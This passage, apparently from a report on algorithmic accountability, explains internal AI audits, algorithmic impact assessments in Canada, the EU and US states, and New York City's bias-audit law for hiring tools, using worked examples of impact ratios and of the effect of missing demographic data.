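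Engineers may also have a reason to keep quiet about what they find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to describe dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. American companies have lost cases partly because of such documents, as Ford did in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a case about a car whose fuel tank caught fire after a collision. A thorough audit file contains many descriptions of dangers. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that organisations often ask about their liability for audit work, and that this worry is a main reason to hire a contractor instead of doing the work in-house.

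*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that the documentation should be compulsory. A company that investigates and records a risk would then no longer be at a disadvantage to a competitor that never looked. This is plausible, but neither work measures how often engineers leave things out of the record. A rule could also make the documents vaguer rather than franker, unless someone checks them.

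### The skills and people an audit needs

Engineers start by designing the measurements, because two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 of the men and 280 of the women are qualified. A résumé-screening tool passes 75% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else. It therefore passes 300 men and 210 women, an impact ratio of 0.70, which falls short of the four-fifths rule. But the tool treats the groups identically under equal opportunity, another common measure, which compares the pass rates of qualified applicants only.

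A measurement specialist would ask who decided that fewer women were qualified. If that judgement came from past hiring decisions, the second measure may repeat their bias. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which practitioners did not understand the difference between these measures. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in the software, then picked some and used them to justify the model.

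Data engineers prepare the audit extract, the set of records on which the auditors run their tests. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that "90% of the work" was finding out what the tables and columns meant, whether it made sense to join them, and what to measure. The researchers found no tool made for this job. Mistakes in the extract can easily change the audit's result. If the audited tool scored 100 of the rejected women twice, and the engineer joins the application table to the log without removing duplicates, the extract counts 1,100 women instead of 1,000. Their pass rate falls from 21% to 19%, and the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.64.

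Privacy engineers decide how much of this data the auditors can see and what they can publish. They can replace names with codes, keep data on race or health in a separate store, and withhold figures for very small groups. They may also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. Noise of about three people hardly affects a count of 210 but makes a count of four useless, so the engineer and the measurement specialist have to agree on the smallest group to report. Deng and colleagues found that people who understand both privacy and AI are scarce.

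Finally, auditors need a named person to answer their questions, which outside evaluators of AI models have also requested. This person doesn't have to know everything but must know who does, and the contact list from the mapping stage is a good start. Much of the job is explaining things between legal staff, engineers and managers. An interviewee at a start-up described a "culture or communications gap" between legal staff and engineers, and Deng and colleagues report that engineers often lack training in explaining fairness results to managers. The contact person also needs a deputy and written notes, to avoid the situation at the start-up where one officer held most of the governance knowledge in their head.

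### Full access, little outside trust

Raji and colleagues make a good practical case for internal audits. Outsiders usually test a product after its launch, when it may already have harmed people. Internal auditors can have the engineers fix the smile detector before the company installs any booths. Amazon's review of the hiring algorithm it abandoned suggests that such audits can find serious problems.

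Outsiders, however, have little reason to trust the results of an internal audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. An audit can also become a way to manage the company's reputation, and a company that audits itself against its own principles chooses the criteria. Verma and colleagues add that firms carry out internal audits in different ways and rarely share the results, so the public can't tell a strict audit from a lenient one. Internal audits help to control risk in aviation and pharmaceuticals, but those industries also have regulators and other outside checks.

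The internal team already has all the access it needs, so more access can't solve this problem. A company can instead leave evidence that an outsider could check later. Before testing, it can set the criteria and pass marks in writing and publish a cryptographic hash of that document. It can also keep the full design history file and record every recommendation that managers rejected, with the manager's name and reason. If three years of files contain no rejected recommendation and no delayed launch, an outside auditor should ask whether the internal team was ever free to object.

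## Impact assessments: what they ask and what they have achieved

An organisation can run an internal audit only once it has something to test, but it can write an impact assessment earlier, while the system is still a proposal and easy to drop. Canada's version is a good example to work through because it turns the answers into a score. Federal departments must complete it before they use software to make, or help make, decisions about the public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide from the office that sets administrative rules for those departments, explains the questions and the scoring.

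### From purpose to review

Suppose a department wants software that recommends approving or refusing claims for disability benefit. A full assessment would go through nine steps:

1. Purpose. The team describes the decision, why it wants to automate it and what it expects to gain, such as cutting the wait from 20 weeks to eight.
2. Affected people. The team lists who claims the benefit and whom the software may serve badly. People with rare illnesses are an obvious group, because the model has few past cases like theirs to learn from.
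3. Possible harms. The team estimates how likely and how serious each one is. A claimant whom the software wrongly refuses may lose her home before she wins an appeal, which is serious even if it happens to one claimant in 500. The Canadian form also covers how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.
4. Alternatives. A shorter claim form or ten more caseworkers might clear the backlog without any software.
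5. Safeguards. The department could let the software approve claims but send every likely refusal to a caseworker.
6. Consultation. Canadian departments must involve their lawyers from the concept stage. The form also records whom else the team consulted, when, and what concerns they raised.
7. Sign-off. A named senior official accepts the risks that remain.
8. Publication. The department posts the final results on the government's open-data site, in English and French.
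9. Review. The team fills in the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that it still describes what the engineers built. It then updates the form on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### How the answers become a level

The form has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data (55 points) and the impact on people (52) account for almost two-thirds of those points, while the type of decision accounts for only 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. A team that earns at least 80% of those 77 points may take 15% off its risk score.

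The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50% and Level III to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV. The table lists some of the requirements for each level in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
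|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and a check that staff took them |
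| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Suppose the benefits software scores 90 risk points. If the team has 61 points for safeguards and consultation, the score stays at 90, which is 53% of 169 and puts the software in Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. With 62 points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the software in Level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision.

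A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, since the team gets no credit for measures it can't confirm, but not for risks, since missing information can lower the risk score. If the team hasn't found out enough to answer questions worth 8 of the software's 90 risk points, the software scores 82 and falls into Level II without any discount.

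Consultation also counts for little. It is worth at most 10 points, and a department can earn the discount from the other 67 alone.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that sorts employment insurance work reports a low score of 30 risk points under an older version of the form. That score placed the tool in Level I, so the department needed no expert review and no public notice. This may well be reasonable for software that organises officers' workload. Because the department published its answers, an outsider who disagrees can at least say which answers look wrong.

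### Other forms of assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required data protection impact assessments since 2018 for uses of personal data that are likely to pose a high risk to people. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list its safeguards. It has to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate", and it doesn't have to publish the assessment. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

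The fundamental rights impact assessment is newer and covers more than privacy. The EU AI Act's *Article 27* lists six things that a deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

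Article 27 does not require deployers to discuss alternatives or consult anyone. Deployers must send the results to a regulator, and public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. This saves work, but the provider of a résumé tool can't know who applies for jobs at a particular town hall, or whether the recruiters there ever reread rejected applications.

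In 2022, Microsoft published the impact assessment template that its own product teams use. For each intended use, the teams list the people involved and the likely benefits and harms. They also describe uses that the product does not support, and what could happen if it fails or someone misuses it. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on AI impact assessment, offers similar guidance to organisations that want to design their own procedure, including when to assess and who should approve the result. It contains no requirements for a certifier to check.

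### Who has to do one now

| Place | Who must assess | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal departments that automate decisions about the public | In force |
| EU, data protection | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | In force since May 2018 |
| EU, fundamental rights | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
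| California | Businesses under the state's privacy law, for specified risky uses of personal data | In force since January 2026, with later deadlines for existing uses |
| Colorado, privacy law | Businesses under the state's privacy law, for uses of personal data with a heightened risk of harm | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado, AI law | Nobody | Legislature repealed the duty in May 2026 |

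Very large online platforms in the EU also have to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year.

The AI Act classes the résumé tool as high-risk, but it will require a fundamental rights assessment only if the employer using the tool is a public body, such as a city council. A private employer almost certainly needs a data protection assessment already. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

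Colorado's 2024 AI law would have been the broadest American test of impact assessments. It would have required deployers to assess their systems, review them every year and publish a summary, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The legislature first delayed the law, then replaced it before these duties took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

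The new law applies from 1 January 2027. Most of the duties listed in the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), apply once the software is in use. Deployers must tell people that they are using it, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, correct wrong data and offer a human review on request. Enforcement may start later than January. LawFuel reported in June that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block the law. xAI was waiting for the state's final rules before filing that request.

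**California.** The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) announced rules that have required businesses to assess risky new uses of personal data since January 2026. Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025) gives 31 December 2027 as the deadline for assessing uses already under way. By 1 April 2028, businesses must send the agency a summary of their assessments and a statement that they completed them, but not the assessments themselves.

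California's rules come closer than most to setting a pass mark. According to the National Law Review, the goal is to restrict or prohibit a use of personal data if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits to the consumer, the business and the public. However, the business does the weighing itself and can choose whether to involve outside experts.

### A chatbot with no fixed purpose

These forms work best for a system with a single use. The Canadian department assesses a particular decision, and an EU deployer starts from the system's "intended purpose". But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't list its uses in advance. One customer drafts letters with it, another asks whether two medicines are safe together, and a fourteen-year-old talks to it every night.

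If a chatbot's developer assessed only its ten most common uses, and these covered 90% of a million daily conversations, 100,000 conversations a day would fall outside the assessment. Rare uses can also be the most dangerous, as when someone in a mental health crisis turns to the chatbot for help.

Part of the answer is to split the work between the developer and the organisations that use the chatbot. A city council that uses it to write to tenants knows its purpose and its tenants, so it can complete an ordinary assessment. The developer is better placed to assess what matters across many uses, such as how the model treats children, how often it invents facts and what happens when people come to depend on it. The sections on unsupported uses and misuse in Microsoft's template help here, because a team can fill them in without a complete list of purposes.

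The first version of the assessment consists of guesses, so the developer also has to keep checking it against what people do and correcting it. Engineers can remove names and other identifying details from a sample of conversations, sort the sample by topic, and decide in advance what would trigger a review. For example, the triggers could be any new use that exceeds 0.5% of conversations and any sign of serious harm.

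In October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot it had already released on Snapchat, especially the risks to users aged 13 to 17. The regulator closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had produced a more thorough assessment. So a company can assess a general-purpose chatbot well enough to satisfy a regulator, at least on privacy. But Snap did this only after the launch and under threat of an order, and the chatbot stayed available throughout.

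### What happens in practice

Nobody can count the world's impact assessments from public records, because most laws let organisations keep them private. California's agency will have figures for the state from 2028, because the summaries must include the number of assessments.

Canada publishes its assessments, but for years outsiders had no list of the systems that needed them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that people consulted for the 2022–23 review of the directive wanted a public register of automated systems, better and easier-to-find assessments, and a study of whether the existing requirements worked. The aims of the next review still included monitoring how departments apply the policy, according to the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The government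 published a first register of its AI systems in late 2025, so researchers can now start looking for missing assessments.

How thorough an impact assessment is seems to depend more on who does it than on the form they fill in. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Both were legally required to assess the effect on privacy. The State Department did so superficially, while the Department of Homeland Security, which had privacy experts with standing inside the organisation, did much better. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit with Nahar and colleagues' observation that data scientists skipped the difficult parts of detailed templates.

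It is harder to find out whether organisations consult the people affected. The GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the organisation. Canada's assessment awards points for consultation, but an organisation can earn the discount without it, so a high total score doesn't show that anyone spoke to a claimant.

Flaws in an impact assessment have helped to stop a project at least once. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's data protection impact assessment had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The force later resumed using the technology under new policies.

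Assessments that worked as intended would be much harder to find. Canadian departments must publish the final results before a system goes into use. If a team fills in the form at the design stage, sees the problem and drops the project, it has nothing to publish. The public collection therefore contains mainly projects that went ahead, and readers can't tell from it how many were dropped. Departments could fix this with little effort by publishing a short notice, with reasons, whenever they abandon or substantially change a project after an assessment.

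### Who gets to define the harm

Critics object that an organisation assessing itself decides which harms count. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argue that "impacts" are measures that the assessors construct, and that these can poorly reflect the harm people suffer. The vendor of the résumé tool might complete its form accurately, with a careful assessment of the risk of a data leak, and never mention career breaks.

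In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst writes that impact assessment rules aim to make companies think about social effects early, while the design is easy to change, and to leave a record from which regulators and others can learn. Selbst warns that companies tend to adapt the exercise to their own priorities, such as avoiding liability.

The case for assessments as a record is the stronger of the two, provided that someone outside can read them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed a Canadian immigration lawyer who uses the published assessments to understand the software that influences decisions about his clients. In the South Wales case, the police force's own document became evidence against it. A rejected job applicant in California cannot read the full assessment, because the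 employer keeps it. Whether she benefits depends almost entirely on whether the employer considered people like her before it started using the tool.

Canada's scoring partly addresses the critics' objections, because the government writes the questions and a department can't leave out the section on impacts. But the department still chooses its own answers. Expert review provides a check on those answers from Level II upwards, but they also determine whether the system reaches Level II.

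### The cost to smaller firms

Smaller firms and business groups argue that these duties cost too much. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, count annual impact assessments among the old law's most burdensome requirements. The EU accepted a version of this argument when it amended the AI Act, noting that small companies and slightly larger ones need rules in proportion to their means.

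The argument has some force because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose an assessment takes 100 hours at $80 an hour. A vendor with 500 customers spends $16 per customer, while a start-up with five spends $1,600 per customer, and spends it again every year if the law requires annual assessments.

Firms can reduce the cost of impact assessments by reusing work. Kegler Brown notes that California accepts an assessment a business wrote for another law if it contains the required information. EU deployers can refer to sections of their data protection assessment, and anyone may use Canada's questionnaire for free. A vendor can also write the part about its model once and give it to every customer, so each employer only has to describe its own applicants and recruiters.

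Dropping impact assessments from a law doesn't necessarily make it cheap to follow. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of what its new rules will cost. He asks for at least twelve more months to comply. One assessment covers every applicant, but the new duties apply case by case. An employer whose tool contributes to 2,000 rejections will have to provide 2,000 explanations, each within 30 days, and a human review for everyone who asks for one.

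## Bias audits of hiring tools: the measure, the missing data and New York's experience

A bias audit of a hiring tool usually compares how often the tool has favoured applicants of different sexes and races, whereas an impact assessment estimates future effects. New York City has required such audits since July 2023 under Local Law 144, the first law in the world to mandate independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Each audit relies on one simple statistic, the impact ratio, which can change a great deal when the auditor doesn't know some applicants' sex or race.

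### Selection rates, scoring rates and the four-fifths rule

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's selection rate as the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a group's rate is 40% and the highest is 50%, its impact ratio is 0.8.

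Some tools only score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

Few employers use the median as their cut-off, so this ratio can be misleading. In the version of the résumé tool whose scores average 50 for men and 47 for women, with a standard deviation of 10, the median is about 48.5 if equal numbers of men and women apply. Some 56% of the men and 44% of the women score above it, a ratio of 0.79. An employer with many applicants might interview only those who score above 65, which is 6.7% of the men and 3.6% of the women, so its actual ratio is 0.54.

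The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. It is a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 may be able to justify its selection method, and one with 0.85 may still lose a discrimination case.

The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as selection. Suppose a plagiarism detector flags 2% of one group's coding tests and 4% of another's. The ratio is 0.98 if the auditor compares the shares of applicants who pass, but 0.50 if she compares the shares flagged. In the second case, the "most selected" group is the one the tool treats worse.

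### What Local Law 144 requires

Before using a covered tool, an employer or employment agency must do three things:

- It must have a bias audit, no more than a year old, by an auditor with no stake in the employer or the vendor. The audit covers sex, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two.
- It must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. The summary also gives the number of people whose sex or race is unknown and the date the employer began using the tool.
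- It must notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days in advance. The notice explains how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In one of the city's own examples of an audit, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the Asian women, 3 of 12 score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to audit, publish or notify. Lawmakers expected applicants to avoid employers that published bad results, and those employers to press vendors for fairer tools.

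The law also covers fewer tools than its name suggests. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is therefore outside the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers can use the same tool and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The audit also does not cover age or disability.

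### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much difference these people could make. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x more applicants belong to no known group. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate lies between

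s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 belong to this group, its selection rate lies between 27% (40/150), if the tool rejected them all, and 60% (90/150), if it selected them all. Against a top rate of 50%, the impact ratio lies between 0.53 and 1.2. The published figure, which counts only the known applicants, would be 0.8.

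The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that they divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. The auditor can also narrow the range by checking the vendor's records, which should show how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. The table applies both ideas to the example, with the top rate held at 50%.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
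|---|---|---|
| None belongs to the group | 40% | 0.80 |
| All may belong to it, outcomes unknown | 27% to 60% | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| Half belong to it, outcomes unknown | 32% to 52% | 0.64 to 1.04 |
| Any of them may belong to it, and the tool selected 20 of the 50 | 31% to 50% | 0.62 to 1.00 |

Holding the top rate fixed is a simplification, because some of the unknown applicants may belong to the top group and change its rate too.

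The city's other example of an audit has the same weakness. A résumé screener selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and their ratio is a comfortable 0.84. But a note below the figures lists 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black and rejected, the ratio would be 0.51. If only a proportionate share, about 38, were Black and rejected, it would still fall to 0.77.

### What 116 published audits contain

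Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. There is no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so that others could check them.

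In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance. The law compares every group with whichever group did best, and when groups are small, the best result is often a fluke. Suppose a fair tool gives everyone a 50% chance, and each of the 14 combinations of race and sex has 12 applicants. The luckiest group's rate will typically be near 75% and the unluckiest group's near 25%, a ratio of 0.33. This matches the worst ratio in the city's "culture fit" example, where several groups have 12 people or fewer. An auditor told researchers that choosing the comparison group after seeing the data ruins the statistical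 test.

Missing data create the opposite risk, that a reported ratio above 0.8 is higher than the true one. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, far more applicants lacked this information than had given it. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% under the milder assumption.

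Many of the published ratios can't rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, but neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. The bounds are very wide for groups with few known applicants. The ratio for Native Hawaiians, for example, could take almost any value if the race or ethnicity of even a few applicants were unknown.

### Pooled data, invented data and missing details

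The law lets several employers share one audit based on their combined data, as long as each employer that has used the tool contributes its own data. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. At nine of them, the tool selects 50% of both groups. At the tenth, which uses a different cut-off, it selects 50% of one group and 25% of the other. The pooled rates are 50% and 47.5%, so all ten can publish a ratio of 0.95, including the employer whose own ratio is 0.50.

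Readers usually can't tell when this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably shared some analyses. This may have been legal, but an applicant to JetBlue couldn't know how much of the data came from JetBlue.

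Under the rule, an employer may use "test data" when it has too few real applicants for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule sets no minimum, though distinguishing a 50% rate from a 40% rate takes about 385 cases per group. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, and others used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Ratios from such data don't measure how the tool treats people. Another audit based on test data marked every result green, meaning "clear".

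Basic facts about the tools were often missing too:

- 86% of the audits gave no date of first use, although the law requires one.
- 62% did not identify the job for which the employer used the tool.
- 3.4% did not name the auditor.

The law does not require an audit to give the tool's version number. When Gerchick and colleagues compared 2023 and 2024 audits of the same tool, they often couldn't tell whether the ratios had changed because of the applicants, the data selection or a new model. Some employers had also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures were lost unless someone had saved a copy.

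The audits also differed in their arithmetic. By the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the top group. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Engineers could catch both errors before publication with a few lines of code.

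### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Gerchick and colleagues could study only employers that had published something, so Wright and colleagues examined how many had. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer whose audit researchers couldn't find may not use a hiring algorithm, or may believe that the one it uses is outside the law's scope. It may have posted the audit where applicants are unlikely to look, or be waiting for an auditor. It may also have seen a bad result and decided not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so researchers can count the employers that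 comply but not those that violate the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit based on a published ratio could cost far more. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Their applicants may or may not be better off, since nobody has to audit human recruiters for bias.

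Wright and colleagues also counted 386 impact ratios across 13 different reports, and 96% were above 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one would be is 1 − 0.96²³, or 61%. This calculation is only a rough check, because real ratios are not independent and the two teams studied different samples.

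Gerchick and colleagues also count the comparisons by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, and 23% of these sets had a low ratio. A vendor could therefore describe similar results as "96% of ratios meet the four-fifths rule" and a critic as "more than half of audits show a possible violation", and both would be accurate. Both samples probably look better than hiring tools in general, because employers with very poor results have the most reason not to publish them.

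### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, mostly auditors, in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most interviewees liked the law's aims but thought the law was a poor way to achieve them. Several blamed the narrow definition of a covered tool, which vendors and large employers had lobbied for.

Auditors had great difficulty getting data. The law puts duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors to get the data for a proper audit. For others, non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors blocked access. Some clients gave auditors limited data at first and allowed full access only after early results pointed to a problem.

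The city's guidance on choosing a sample was also so loose that, according to one auditor, a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said their firm would never do this, and the interviews don't show how often others do. Readers of a published audit could not detect it, because the summary contains only totals.

Some clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity "because it's sensitive", and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. Auditors also guessed people's sex and race from their names, although Groves and colleagues say the city's rules forbid this.

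The interviews did turn up some benefits. One auditor said the work had given clients a single document describing their AI system and had involved more of their staff in decisions about it. Sixteen interviews from the law's first six months can't show how common these benefits were.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

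Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential problems concerned the quality and independence of the audits, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and conducted the HireVue audits with duplicate results. The 17 problems are suspected violations, and nobody has established how many are real. The 32 companies had all already published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

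The department relied mainly on complaints, but it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that a tool scored them, so better call routing would solve only part of the problem. The department had access to the city's technology office and a formal workbook for checking audits, but seldom used either.

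In its reply, the department wrote that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because people can learn so little from a missing audit. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller identified.

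The city has since gained more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission who became the city's commissioner early in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine, in a speech that autumn, made enforcing existing laws a central part of the city's AI strategy. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees.

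These steps may lead to tougher enforcement of Local Law 144, but there is little evidence of that yet. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still said only that enforcement could tighten if the department carried out the recommendations.

Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily. Illinois also requires no audit, but it has prohibited discriminatory effects from AI in employment decisions since January 2026, so an employer there can break the law with a ratio that New York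 would only require it to publish.

### Measuring group differences without group data

Engineers often have to measure how a tool treats men and women, or Black and white applicants, without knowing who belongs to which group. They can ask applicants, estimate each applicant's group statistically, or have someone else hold the data. Each option raises a privacy objection.

**Self-report.** The application form can end with voluntary questions about sex and race. Engineers should store the answers apart from the application, so that they reach neither the recruiter nor the model, and let the auditors join the records later. Raising the response rate is the most direct way to narrow the bounds. In the earlier example, with 10 unknown applicants instead of 50, the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91.

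Applicants may reasonably doubt that their answers will stay separate from the decision. The company also holds sensitive data on thousands of people it never hired, and a leak could expose all of them. European data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity for reasons like these. A short retention period reduces the risk, but the company has to keep the data until the yearly audit. Applicants who decline to answer may also differ from those who answer, so the auditor should always report the selection rate of the unknown group.

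**Statistical inference.** An auditor can estimate a person's sex from a first name. For race, a common American method combines the surname with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group. Errors in these estimates tend to hide bias. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply through the résumé tool, and the inference puts a random 20% of each sex in the wrong group. The apparent pass rates are then 28.2% for men and 22.8% for women, instead of the true 30% and 21%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so the tool seems to meet the four-fifths rule.

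An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it. Here the apparent gap is 5.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2) gives the true gap of 9 points. This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions. They may well be related if, for example, the tool reacts to names. To measure the error rate, the auditor also needs some applicants who have stated their group, so inference can't replace self-report entirely.

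The privacy objection is stronger here because the method gives people a label they never provided, even if they chose "prefer not to say", and the label may be wrong. Inferred labels can still be useful for internal monitoring between audits, but they don't satisfy New York's rules. Engineers also have to keep them out of the hiring model. Illinois, for instance, forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

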